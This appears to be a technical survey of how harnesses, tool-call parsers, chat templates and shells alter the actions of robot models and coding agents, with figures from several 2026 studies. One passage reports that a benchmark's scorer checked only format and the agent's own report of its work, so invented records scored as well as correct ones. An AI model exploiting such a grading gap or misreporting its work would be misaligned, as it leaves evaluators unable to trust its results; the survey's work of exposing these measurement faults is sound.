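Comparing a robot arm's movement with its command can miss a number read under the wrong convention, even though measuring movement seems like the natural counterpart to recording the clicks that reach a desktop application. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* makes this comparison by subtracting the gripper's pose before a step from its pose afterwards and checking the result against the command. If the controller wrongly reads 0.41 as an increment and the arm moves 0.41 m, the command and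 the movement agree. The measurement shows that the arm moved as the controller directed, but the fault occurred before that.

Replaying a movement from the model's training data would be a better test. The harness moves the arm to the same starting position and sends it the recorded action numbers, and the arm should roughly retrace the demonstration. The training data fixes the meaning of the numbers, so this test needs no second program. It doesn't check the model's inputs.

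### The audit of 22 robot-benchmark bugs

Chen and colleagues audited seven robot benchmarks in September 2026 and found 22 bugs. Nine are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the program that checks success. Six give the model a wrong prompt or start the task in a wrong scene. The other seven, including the MuJoCo fault, make runs hard to reproduce. None of the 22 bugs changes an action between the model and the robot.

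Some of these bugs produce the same symptom as a misread action, a success rate near zero. Such a score is a good reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't show that the fault is in the actions. In one group of tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO, the baseline model succeeded 0.4% of the time because the benchmark was taking its instructions from outdated filenames. A robot could be told to turn a stove on when the checker required it to be off. With the right instructions, the success rate rose to 53.2%.

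The absence of action faults from the list is weak evidence that they are rare. Chen and colleagues were studying approximations that make VLAs faster, and they began with tasks where a faster version beat the original. Both versions used the same action interface, so a misread convention would usually push both success rates towards zero and wouldn't create the gap that prompted their search.

They did find that the simulator changes movements in one way, which they class as a design limitation, not a bug. They measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for a faster method called ProbeFlow. In simulation, its raw outputs had 2.16 times the baseline's jerk, but the arm's actual motion had only 0.92 times. On a real robot, the motion had 1.43 times the baseline's jerk. The difference is probably due in part to the simulator retiming each path to respect limits on the arm's motion.

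If the convention is that the model's numbers specify only a path, retiming preserves the action. If the numbers also specify when the arm should reach each point, the simulator has changed the action, and the change hides a weakness in the faster method.

Chen and colleagues propose a new score that penalises jerky outputs by giving the jerkiest of four methods only 0.4 points for each success. On a scanning task, this lowers ProbeFlow, the jerkiest, from 36 to 14.4 (0.4 × 36). The drop doesn't measure failures on a real robot.

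## Tool calls changed while the model's output is parsed

A tool call names its arguments, so software is less likely to misread it than a robot's bare list of numbers. But software still has to extract the call from the model's text, and many agent logs begin after this step. If the software alters an argument, such a log shows the altered value as if the model had chosen it.

### From raw text to a structured call

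A call usually passes through these steps:

1. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, writes the conversation and the tool descriptions into one long string, in the format the model learned in training.
2. The model continues the string. It marks off a call with special tokens, which are reserved symbols that ordinary text doesn't contain.
3. A tool-call parser looks for these tokens and copies out the tool's name and arguments.
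4. A converter gives each value a type, such as string or number.
5. A validator checks the call against the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments, their types and which ones are required.

In the tool-call format of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, each argument includes its type. In an example from the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, the model calls a tool named `python` with the argument `code`, which has the type `string` and the value `print(1)`. vLLM's parser removes the format's markers and returns a call with `code` set to `print(1)`.

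Parsers can miss a tool call entirely. CaryH, a user on a Hugging Face forum, reported that vLLM returned a complete weather request from the earlier Kimi K2 as plain text, including its markers, instead of as a call. Parsers can also corrupt a call while the output is still streaming. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that open-source parsers connected to the Laguna models could produce an invalid call when a chunk of streamed text contained more than one token. The same text might have parsed correctly in smaller chunks.

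Conversion faults are harder to notice. In a constructed example, a model looks up a Dresden address and emits the postcode "01067". The converter turns it into a number, which drops the leading zero, and then back into a string because the schema requires one. The validator accepts "1067" because it checks the value's type, not whether the postcode exists. The log then makes it look as if the model got the postcode wrong. On the next turn, the chat template writes the parsed call back into the conversation, so the model also reads "1067" as its own earlier request.

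### A format mismatch that hid every call

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how much this step can distort a benchmark score. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models write correct tool calls. On simple Python calls, the same weights scored 0.00 with the template and parser recommended for the wider Qwen2.5 family and 0.96 with a template and parser made for the Coder model. On tasks with several turns, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.19.

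In the failing set-up, 166 of the model's 200 responses contained a call in JSON, a common data format, but the parser found none of them. Wang and Sang then ran a more tolerant extractor over the 100 stored responses to the simple tasks. It recovered 97 well-formed calls, and 92 of those passed the benchmark's official check. This is strong evidence that the parser was at fault, because the model didn't generate any new text.

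The template and the parser each worked correctly by their own rules, but they have to use the same format. Replacing either one alone recovered none of the 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. The server returned a normal response with an empty list of calls and no error, as it would if the model had not called a tool.

Whether this counts as a harness error depends on the prompt. If the template required certain markers around a call, leaving them out was a model error. Otherwise, the harness lost a correct call. In both cases, a score of 0.00 is a poor measure of whether the model can choose a tool and fill in its arguments.

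Such a mismatch can affect larger models more, because they write more calls that the parser misses. Wang and Sang tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 100 programming problems each. The number of outputs with an undetected call rose from 0 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest, while the server reported zero calls for all five.

Recovering the calls doesn't necessarily raise the success rate much. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the repair increased executed calls from 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. The seven tasks solved without any calls were probably ones where the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged. In a training experiment, correcting the parser increased tool executions from 10 to 16,844, but the model did no better on held-out problems. A fault that blocks every action can lower a weak model's success rate only slightly,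 because the model would have failed most of the tasks anyway.

### Kimi K2 on different hosts

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, so any company can host the model. After complaints about its tool calls, the company released a test for hosts, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It uses two measures:

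- Trigger similarity compares when the host returns a tool call with when the official service does. Precision *P* is the share of the host's calls where the official service also made one, and recall *R* is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. The score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
- Schema accuracy is the share of the returned calls that match the tool's schema.

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer reports running this test on vLLM. The first run produced 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service.

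| | Official service | vLLM before fixes | vLLM after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ended in a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema errors | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors after the fixes, but Moonshot's published results match the post's table. The developer found three causes.

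The most damaging fault was a missing marker at the end of the prompt, where the assistant's turn should open. Without it, Kimi K2 often continued in plain text instead of making a call. The template adds the marker only if it receives a certain parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes only parameters that the template function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all, so vLLM dropped it. The developer found the fault by rendering the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished string to a lower-level interface, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then listed the parameter by name.

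The second cause was in the conversation history. When an earlier message contained only a tool call, vLLM converted the message's empty text string into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template only handled strings, so it inserted the list into the prompt as code. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

The third fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 should give each call an ID such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote `search:2`. The parser took the tool's name from the part after the dot, so when there was no dot, it raised an internal error and discarded the whole call. The model tended to write these short IDs when the history contained them. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old IDs before passing the history to the model, and the company advises other hosts to do the same.

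Only the last of these three faults dropped a call the model had already written. The other two changed the model's input, which changed its output. So most of the rise from 218 to 1,007 valid calls came from better prompts, and comparing emitted with executed calls would have missed the main fault.

Many of the remaining errors came from the model, which sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would lead to a tool the request didn't offer. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi K2 at the time. In Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025, vLLM and five other providers or programs had schema accuracies between 72% and 76%, perhaps because they lacked this safeguard. Five other hosts reached 100%.

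Schema accuracy is misleading on its own because it covers only the calls that the parser recognised. A parser that loses half the calls can still score 100%, and vLLM's score fell from 88% to 76% even as vLLM got much better. Trigger similarity detects such losses. After the fixes, vLLM scored 83.57% on this measure, while repeated runs of the official service matched each other at about 84%, so vLLM had little room left to improve.

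The hosting company Groq had the opposite pattern, with 100% schema accuracy but a trigger similarity of 69.52%, below Moonshot's threshold of 80%. Lost calls could produce this result, but so could a model that calls tools less often. In a forum reply, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq announced that its parser would check more thoroughly for failed attempts at a call and return an error when it found one. The harness can then at least retry a call that would otherwise have been lost silently.

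Neither measure can detect an argument that the parser changed to another valid value, so a call with the postcode "1067" would pass both. The verifier also can't separate parsing faults from other differences between hosts. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs that run the same models and found that Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama scored ten points below the reference on a set of maths problems, which don't need tool calls.

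Moonshot's successor test addresses part of this. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot AI published with Kimi K2.6, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. The new test checks those settings first, then runs the tool-call test and four benchmarks, each aimed at a different part of the host's system, such as image processing or long outputs. This helps locate a host's faults, but the test still compares results rather than checking the parsed call against the model's raw text.

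### Repairing calls on purpose

Some harnesses rewrite calls deliberately. Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel (2024), in *RepairAgent*, built an early agent that fixes bugs in Java programs. Its model, GPT-3.5, sometimes supplied an argument called `path` to a tool that expected `file_path`. The harness repaired such calls in three steps:

1. If the requested tool doesn't exist, it looks for one whose name contains the requested name or is contained in it. Failing that, it accepts a name that differs by only a few characters.
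2. It matches argument names in the same way, so `path` becomes `file_path`.
3. It replaces invalid values, for instance by substituting a real file path for one that doesn't exist.

If the harness finds no match, or several, it reports the problem and lets the model try again. For example, a request for a tool called `tests` would match both `run_tests` and `extract_tests`, so the model would have to choose one.

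The first two steps are good engineering when only one reading is plausible. Rejecting `path` would require another model call and provide no useful information. The third step is riskier, because a reference to a missing file may reflect a broader mistake about the project, and the substitution applies the model's action to a file it did not specify. RepairAgent limits the damage by undoing any edit that fails the project's tests.

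In an evaluation, even a harmless repair hides a model error, as when a harness reads a misspelled `limt=5` as `limit=5`. RepairAgent fixed 164 of 835 bugs. Bouzenia and colleagues tested versions of the agent without its search tools, its long-term memory and the rules that guide its tool choice. They didn't test one without the step that repairs tool calls, so their results don't show how many of the 164 fixes depended on it.

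*Beyond Prompts* (2026) tests PRISM, a system that searches for improvements to a harness, including rules that rename arguments (`expression` becomes `math_expression`), convert types and unwrap JSON. On BFCL, better prompts alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, and the full system with these rules raised it by 14.2. BFCL grades models on exact names and types, so the rules correct mistakes that the benchmark is meant to detect.

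Constrained decoding can hide an error even earlier, by preventing the model from writing it. In a test by Wang and Sang, Llama-3.1-8B was supposed to test its code with the `run_tests` tool, but in 22 of 100 problems it tried to call the function it had been asked to write instead. When a constraint allowed only valid calls, these errors disappeared, and the number of solved problems rose from 44 to 61. The raw output under the constraint is already correct, so comparing it with the parsed call finds no repair, and only the decoding settings show that the output was constrained.

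### When the harness makes the decisions

A harness can also take actions that the model never requested. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had helped to build. The agent is supposed to download trade records page by page from a simulated service, cope with temporary errors, remove duplicates and totals, and submit a clean set, but the standard harness did nearly all of this itself. Kimi and Claude models both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

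In a separate fault, the scoring checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

Zhang and colleagues compared the standard harness with a slim one that left every decision to the model, using one task and seven models with five runs each. They scored each run both by the original rules and against the true records. With the standard harness, all seven models submitted byte-identical files, so they tied under both scoring methods. With the slim harness and the true records, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.000. Under the original rules, Llama still scored 0.523, although its submissions contained no correct records.

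With the slim harness, GPT-4o first requested page 0 from a service that numbers pages from 1. In a follow-up of 30 runs, it tried another page and solved the task in 14. In the other 16, it repeated the failed call and then submitted no records. The standard harness chose the pages itself, so GPT-4o could not make this error there.

Removing the harness's help also distorts the results, because with the slim harness the model has to write out every record again in its submission. Llama obtained about 83% of the records when the harness handled paging and wrote the final file, but submitted an empty set when it had to do everything itself. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how it handles errors and duplicates. A larger task has 750 records of about 54 tokens each, so a full submission needs some 40,000 tokens, and the models had at most 12,000. Zhang and colleagues were right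 to leave that task out of their main results.

They also ran three models through the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks run for each combination of model and harness. The differences were not statistically significant. The ComtradeBench result is much stronger, but it comes from one artificial type of task whose harness was unusually helpful.

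Their sensible rule is that a benchmark score can support a claim about a model's decisions only if the model makes those decisions. Otherwise, the developers should let the model make them or report the result as a score for the whole system.

The check also has to trace each executed action back to the call that requested it, in order to find actions the harness added. Checking only that each emitted call ran correctly would miss them, because the harness delivers the model's few calls faithfully. If the model emitted one download call and the service received five, the harness added the other four.

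### What to store

All of these checks depend on keeping the raw output next to the parsed call. Wang and Sang could recover the 92 correct calls only because they had stored the model's text. But they cut stored outputs off at 4,000 characters, and 18 of 100 first outputs from their largest model reached that limit, so they may have missed some calls. The stored text should be complete. Storing token IDs is even better, because a special token can look identical to the same characters typed as ordinary text.

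To explain why the model wrote a particular output, developers need the raw output, the final prompt as the template rendered it, the decoding constraints, and the versions of the template, the parser and the program that ran the model. Researchers often don't even name that program. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a survey of papers that ran language models locally. Of those without published code, only about 36% named the program.

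A harness that repairs calls should record each call before and after the change. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) shows how to make this type of intervention visible. Its software can reword tool errors before the model reads them. This is off by default, and the software attaches a note to each response that lists the errors it detected and says whether it changed the conversation.

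With these records, a developer can parse the raw text again and compare the result with the logged call, using a separate, more tolerant parser because the original would repeat its errors. For streamed output, the developer also needs the original chunks, since a fault like the one in the Laguna report may disappear when the parser receives the whole text at once.

Customers of a hosted model often can't do any of this, because the provider returns only the parsed call. They can send the same requests to several hosts, as Moonshot's verifier does, and learn that one behaves differently. But they need the provider's raw output to tell whether the model wrote a different call or the parser changed it.

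## Shell commands: how often coding agents' calls are changed

After a parser extracts a coding agent's call, the command in it passes through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and then to whatever program the shell starts. Yang and colleagues measured how often commands change meaning along the way, mainly using data from developers who were using Claude Code and Codex for their ordinary work.

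### The five hops of a command

Suppose an agent on Windows wants to save its work in Git, a version-control program, with the message `Fix "save" button`. It emits the command `git commit -m 'Fix "save" button'` for PowerShell, which then passes through five hops:

1. Tool serialization: the harness writes the call's arguments out as data, usually in JSON, for the code that runs the tool. JSON needs a backslash before each inner double quote, and the receiving code has to remove it again.
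2. Host wrapper: the harness may add text of its own to the command, for instance to keep track of the working folder, and starts a shell with the result.
3. Shell parse: PowerShell splits the text into a program and its arguments, and removes the outer single quotes.
4. Process interface: the operating system starts Git and hands over the arguments.
5. Target parser: Git reads `-m` as an option and takes the next argument as the message.

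The fourth hop differs between Linux and Windows. Linux passes a program its arguments as separate strings. Windows passes one long string, so the shell has to join the arguments and the program has to split them in the same places. If the shell and the program handle quotes differently, the program ends up with different arguments from the ones the shell parsed.

### Four ways a command can change

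Yang and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms. In constructed examples, they look like this:

| Mechanism | What the model emits | What the program receives | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote consumption | `git commit -m 'Fix "save" button'` | The message `Fix save button` | PowerShell 5.1 starts a program |
| Re-expansion | `%PATH%`, meant as literal text | The computer's list of program folders | A Windows batch file reads its arguments |
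| Truncation | A two-line command | Only the first line | cmd.exe, an older Windows shell, parses the command |
| Arity change | `python tool.py "" report.txt` | One argument after the script's name instead of two | PowerShell 5.1 drops the empty argument |

Lost quotes can also cause an argument to be split. If the commit message is `Fix "save as" button`, losing the quotes leaves the space between "save" and "as" unquoted, so Git receives the message `Fix save` and an extra argument, `as button`, which it treats as a file name.

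Re-expansion also occurs in Bash when a harness types commands into an interactive session. Inside double quotes, Bash replaces `!now` with the most recent command that began with "now". If an agent issues `git commit -m "Stop!now"`, the commit message may contain an old command. If there is no such command, Bash reports "event not found" and doesn't run any of the line.

Git Bash, the version of Bash that comes with Git for Windows, runs on a compatibility layer called MSYS2, which cuts off quoted arguments at 8,186 UTF-16 code units (roughly, characters) and merges pairs of backslashes into single ones. Yang and colleagues list both faults under truncation, although merging backslashes leaves most of the text in place.

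Merged backslashes are dangerous because the result is often still valid code. In Python, `"C:\\new"` means the folder `C:\new`, because the first backslash escapes the second. After merging, the string becomes `"C:\new"`, and Python interprets `\n` as a line break. Python raises no error at that point, and the script continues with the wrong path.

### 47,828 calls from one company

The Windows data contain 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions, which six developers at one company ran over 11 weeks. Claude Code and Codex made the calls through Git Bash and Windows PowerShell 5.1. Yang and colleagues created no sessions for the study and left out the developers' work on the study itself.

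Most shell calls are too simple to go wrong in these ways. `git status` has no quotes to lose. The study therefore concentrates on "exposed" calls, which it selects by their text alone:

- A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, is at least 1,000 characters long, or contains a heredoc, a block of text embedded in the command that often holds a whole script.
- A PowerShell call is exposed if it starts a separate program with fixed arguments, at least one of which is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or white space.

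By this definition, 11,982 calls were exposed, about a quarter of the total. Yang and colleagues replayed them with probes that report what arrives without executing the command, and 1,199 arrived as a different action. That is 10.0% of the exposed calls and about 2.5% of all calls. The 2.5% figure better reflects how often these developers' agents ran into the problem, because the 10.0% figure leaves out the simple commands that make up most of an agent's work. The definition doesn't seem to have missed many affected calls, since no Bash call outside the exposed set changed in the replay.

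| Harness and shell | Exposed calls | Changed calls | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |

In Git Bash, the risk of a call being changed depended heavily on its content and length. Of the exposed calls with a backslash pair, 67.0% were changed, and so was every call of at least 8,000 characters.

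Of the 663 Bash calls that ran with merged backslashes, 535 (80.7%) returned no sign of an error. The 11 commands that ran after being cut short all failed with an error. The other 228 changed Bash calls never ran in their changed form. INTACT, a repair by Yang and colleagues that the developers were using in the last three weeks of the study, rerouted 227 of them, and the remaining one stopped at Claude Code's approval prompt.

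Silent changes aren't always harmful. A missing backslash in a progress message makes no practical difference, while one in a search pattern can make the agent miss every match. In all 535 calls, the command that ran differed from the one the model emitted, but the count doesn't separate trivial consequences from serious ones.

The replay also missed some changes because it used the shortest wrapper each harness generates. Wrappers in the real sessions were sometimes longer, which left less room for the command before the cut. Another 231 Bash calls failed in the sessions for this reason but arrived intact in the replay. Including them raises the total to 1,430, or about 3.0% of all calls. These failures were all loud, so the silent share falls to about 59% (535 of the 905 Bash calls that ran in a changed form by this wider count).

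A few long sessions strongly influence these percentages. All 7,491 exposed Bash calls came from 39 sessions, 30 of which had at least one changed call. Of the 27 sessions with 100 or more Bash calls, 23 did. Across both shells, 65 of the 199 sessions with any exposed calls had a changed call. Someone who used Git Bash heavily at this company was therefore very likely to encounter the fault, but data from six developers is limited evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

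### Two outside developers had far fewer changes

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to 1,921 Windows calls from two developers outside the company. They found the same kinds of change, but only in 5 of one developer's 605 exposed calls and 2 of the other's 52. That is 7 of 657 calls (1.1%), compared with about 66 expected at the company's rate. All seven changes were silent.

The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, although the 657 calls provide less evidence than independent calls would, because calls in the same session often resemble each other. Differences in how people use the shell are a more likely explanation. Git Bash has many more opportunities to damage commands in a project full of Windows paths and long embedded scripts than in one where the agent mostly runs tests.

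A third Windows source falls in between. When Yang and colleagues replayed 9,032 program launches through a company's desktop agent, 197 changed, or 2.2%.

### Linux: the method of delivery matters

On Linux, a harness usually runs a command by starting Bash and passing the whole command as a single argument. Yang and colleagues found no changes with this method. They checked 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers using Codex and Claude Code on a shared machine, and 161,214 Codex calls from outside sessions that they had kept separate from the main data. These counts include all calls, not just exposed ones, so they should be compared with the 2.5% rate on Windows. At that rate, about 4,000 of the 161,214 calls would have changed.

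Claude Code and Codex appear in both sets of data, so the models' commands are unlikely to explain the difference. But Linux doesn't protect a command if the harness processes it before Bash does. Using five collections of commands and no model, Yang and colleagues compared several methods:

| What happens to the command on Linux | Silent changes | Loud changes |
|---|---|---|
| The harness passes it to Bash as an argument | 0 | 0 |
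| Terminus-2 types it into an interactive Bash session | 4 | 3 |
| SWE-ReX splits it and rejoins the parts with semicolons | 12 | 1 |
| OpenHands escapes special characters in it | 29 | 5 |
| dash, a simpler shell than Bash, parses it | 45 | 27 |

These are counts without a common denominator, so they show which methods are unsafe but not how often each one fails in practice.

The evidence is better for typed commands. The main triggers for changes are `!` and the tab character. In an interactive shell, Tab starts completion, so a tab in a program's indentation can turn into a suggested file name. Yang and colleagues typed 1,118 programs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and software tasks, as Python commands. Each program contained an expandable `!`, and 1,113 of them changed, compared with 2 of 12,030 programs that contained neither trigger.

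But agents seldom type such text. In 4,434 public runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 245 batches of keystrokes contained a trigger. Of these, 186 changed when replayed, affecting 137 of the 4,356 scored runs, or about 3%.

A search of 203,710 public agent logs found the same pattern. The error "event not found" appeared in 1,532 of the 113,674 logs from harnesses that type into an interactive Bash session, and in none of the 90,036 logs from harnesses that don't. This is the easiest part of the study for others to check, because the logs are public and the search uses a fixed phrase. The search covers only one fault that produces an error message, so it doesn't show how many typed commands were changed without one.

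The figures for dash depend on which shell the harness's prompt specifies. Aider, an open-source coding agent, asks the model for Bash commands but runs them with `/bin/sh`, which is dash on some Linux systems. Five of Terminal-Bench 2's reference solutions stopped when run in dash because they use `set -o pipefail`, a setting that this version of dash rejects. If the prompt had asked for commands that work in dash, the same commands would have counted as a model error.

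### Other harnesses on Windows

Yang and colleagues tested ten harnesses in all, and each of them changed at least one call on at least one system. For harnesses without a large set of real sessions, they used smaller samples, including 20 payloads, which are test values with awkward combinations of quotes, backslashes, line breaks and other special characters. The Windows results for these harnesses were:

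| Harness | Changed | Sample | Hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 30 of 31 | Multi-line commands | Shell parse |
| OpenCode | 12 of 99 | Exposed calls | Process interface |
| Aider | 4 of 20 | Payloads | Host wrapper and process interface |
| DeepSeek Harness | 2 of 20 | Payloads | Process interface |
| Gemini CLI | 2 of 20 | Payloads | Process interface |

This table doesn't support a ranking of the harnesses. The payloads were chosen to be difficult, so two changed payloads out of 20 do not mean that Gemini CLI damages a tenth of its users' commands. Qwen Code uses cmd.exe, which stops at the first line break, so its result is serious for anyone who runs short scripts through it. The 30 changed commands ran as empty programs. A model that gets no error from one of them could reasonably treat its script as finished. Whenever a harness changed a payload, it also reported success.

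Most of the other faults come from PowerShell 5.1. In the company's sessions, the harness delivered the script to PowerShell intact, and PowerShell then passed the wrong arguments to the program it started. Of the 297 affected calls, 196 lost a double quote and 127 reached the program with a different number of arguments, so at least 26 had both problems. Under the definitions used here, these are runtime errors, though the harness developer could prevent them by starting a different shell or preparing the arguments differently.

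It is debatable whether all 297 belong in the total. PowerShell 5.1's behaviour is well known, and its users learn to put a backslash before an inner double quote, so one could argue that a model told to write for PowerShell 5.1 makes an error when it leaves the backslash out. Yang and colleagues reject this because PowerShell parses the argument correctly and damages it afterwards. Their position is consistent with defining the action by the shell's own rules. The opposing view would still not explain the 902 changes in Git Bash, about three-quarters of the total, where the command changed before Bash parsed it.

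### Tools reached through MCP

An agent can also run commands outside its own harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which run in separate programs called MCP servers. An MCP server can start a shell, and the agent then depends on how the server's developer wrote the code that does this.

Yang and colleagues sent the 20 payloads through 22 MCP servers, and 10 of the servers changed at least one payload. Six servers pass a whole command to a shell as one string. Four of these six changed a payload on Windows, but none of the four that ran on Linux changed one there. Three servers that pass a commit message to Git changed nothing on either system.

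Even a server that uses no shell can alter a value. Of the four that pass structured values to their own back end, some produced changes like these:

- A server that downloads web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash.
- A database server described a table that doesn't exist when the table's name needed quoting.
- On Windows, a file server asked to write a file called `a:b` put the text in a hidden stream attached to the file `a`.

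Each server reported success, and none of the tool descriptions mentioned the behaviour. The first change is probably harmless, since web browsers make the same substitution. The third could easily mislead an agent, because the text is on the disk but someone who opens `a` in the normal way won't see it.

### Parse errors that looked like the model's mistakes

In the company's sessions, 709 calls returned an error message about parsing or quoting, and 426 of these were parse errors from Bash or Python. Such a message normally suggests that the model wrote a faulty command. Yang and colleagues traced them as follows:

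| Source of the error | Calls |
|---|---|
| The path changed a valid command | 306 |
| The model's command was already invalid | 84 |
| The command arrived intact, but a further interpreter that it started reported an error | 36 |

About 72% of these parse errors, 306 in all, came from the path. Of these, 253 were commands cut short, 46 had merged backslashes, and 7 had a quotation mark left open by the wrapper. When a long command is cut short, Bash may report an unclosed quote even though the log contains the complete command with the quote closed.

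The proportion would be very different in other settings, because nearly all of these errors depend on faults in Git Bash. On Linux, in a harness that passes commands to Bash as an argument, a parse error is much more likely to be the model's mistake.

### Independent evidence

The study is a preprint dated 3 October 2026, and no other group seems to have repeated its counts. Yang and colleagues have a stake in the result, because they offer INTACT as the remedy and a commercial product already uses it. They haven't released the text of the company's sessions, which is understandable for private work but means that outsiders can't recount the 1,199 changes. The mechanisms are much easier to confirm than the rates, since anyone with a Windows machine can test them.

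The closest separate measurement is *QuoteBench* (2026), which contains 56 tasks based on recurring quoting and escaping failures. It found that a correct command can fail because of how the harness delivers it. This effect persisted across changes to the model's effort setting, repeated runs, different versions of the standard command-line tools, and new test values. But the tasks were built to trigger these faults, so the results can't be used to estimate how often they occur in ordinary work.

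User reports support some of the details. One firm's working notes, *feedback windows quote stripping*, record that double quotes disappear from command arguments on Windows without a clear error. They also record that Git Bash merges backslashes in heredocs even when single quotes should protect them. In a forum post from March 2025, *Commands failing due to truncated start*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that 10–50% of the agent's commands in Git Bash lost their first few characters. Yang and colleagues did not measure this fault, and the percentage is one person's impression.

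There are also reports of changed commands on Linux, where Yang and colleagues found none. A small repair script, systemtwosecurity's *claude-bash-fix*, was written because Claude Code turned `$(cmd)`, which inserts another command's output, into `\$ ( cmd )`. Claude Code also inserted `< /dev/null` before pipes, which connect one command to the next. The script's description lists macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux as affected. If this is right, the Linux result holds only for the versions and calls that Yang and colleagues tested, and a harness update could bring such faults back.

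### Responses from vendors

The PowerShell fault is older than coding agents. *Quoting issues with PowerShell*, from the documentation for Microsoft's cloud command-line tool, Azure CLI, describes it as a known issue. PowerShell's developers first tried to fix it with an experimental feature. According to the GitHub bug report *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes*, the feature solved the problem on Linux and similar systems but broke some calls to cmd.exe.

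PowerShell 7.3 then changed how it passes inner quotes, which broke commands written with the old workaround, according to a reply in a GitHub discussion. A model therefore has to quote its command for the version that will run it, because the extra backslash that preserves a quote in 5.1 can add an unwanted character in 7.3. Yang and colleagues note that Codex has an open issue, number 11360, about quoting PowerShell commands.

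Anthropic has fixed several faults of this type in Claude Code. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.47*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix for commands split over several lines with backslashes, which could gain extra empty arguments. Anthropic's changelog also lists a fix for `!` in commands joined by pipes. Before that fix, a filter such as `jq 'select(.x != .y)'` could fail even though the model had written it correctly.

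Claude Code can now run on Windows without Git Bash. If Bash is missing, it uses PowerShell as its shell tool, according to Anthropic's documentation. This avoids the damage done by MSYS2, but PowerShell 5.1 could lose quotes and drop arguments instead. In the company's sessions, 5.2% of Claude Code's exposed PowerShell calls were changed, compared with 12.0% of its exposed Bash calls, so the switch would have been an improvement if the calls had been comparable.

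The most direct response, Claude Code version 2.1.335, came two months after the preprint. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of vendors' announcements, first listed it on 3 December. On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, Claude Code now either passes long commands to Git Bash whole or refuses them with a message. Organisations that use other software to inspect command lines can go back to sending each command as a single argument, with a warning that long commands may then fail. The entry includes nothing about merged backslashes, which caused the 535 silent changes.

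## Shell commands: finding the step that changed the call

Running the same stored command along a second path and comparing the results can show whether a failed command changed on the way. *QuoteBench*, a set of quoting tasks by Li, Zhang and colleagues, does this for Bash. Yang and colleagues' protocol records what arrives at each hop, so it can also locate the change.

### One stored command, two paths

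The 56 tasks cover 14 kinds of operation, such as writing a file or making a Git commit. Each kind has one easy task and three hard ones with awkward text. One of the hard tasks asks for a file that contains a backslash, both types of quotation mark and the word `date` in backticks. Bash runs text between backticks as a command, so a command that doesn't prevent this writes today's date into the file instead of the word. A model gets one attempt at each task, and a script checks the exact result.

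Li and colleagues told eight models that Bash would run their replies exactly as written. They stored each reply and ran it in two ways. The direct path ran it as written. The nested path pasted it between the double quotes of another command, `bash -c "..."`, so one shell parsed it before a second shell ran it. Commands for a remote machine or a container are often nested this way.

In a constructed example, the model writes `echo "two words" > out.txt`. The direct path creates a file containing "two words". On the nested path, the first shell receives `bash -c "echo "two words" > out.txt"` and parses the model's first quotation mark as the end of the outer string. The second shell runs only `echo two`, so it prints "two" on the screen, creates no file and reports no error.

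Of the 448 stored replies, 415 succeeded on the direct path, but only 123 of those also succeeded on the nested path. The other 33 failed on both. Both runs used the same reply, so the extra shell must have caused the difference. It lowered each model's success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points. Even on the easy tasks, the drop was 29 to 57 points, because models routinely use double quotes.

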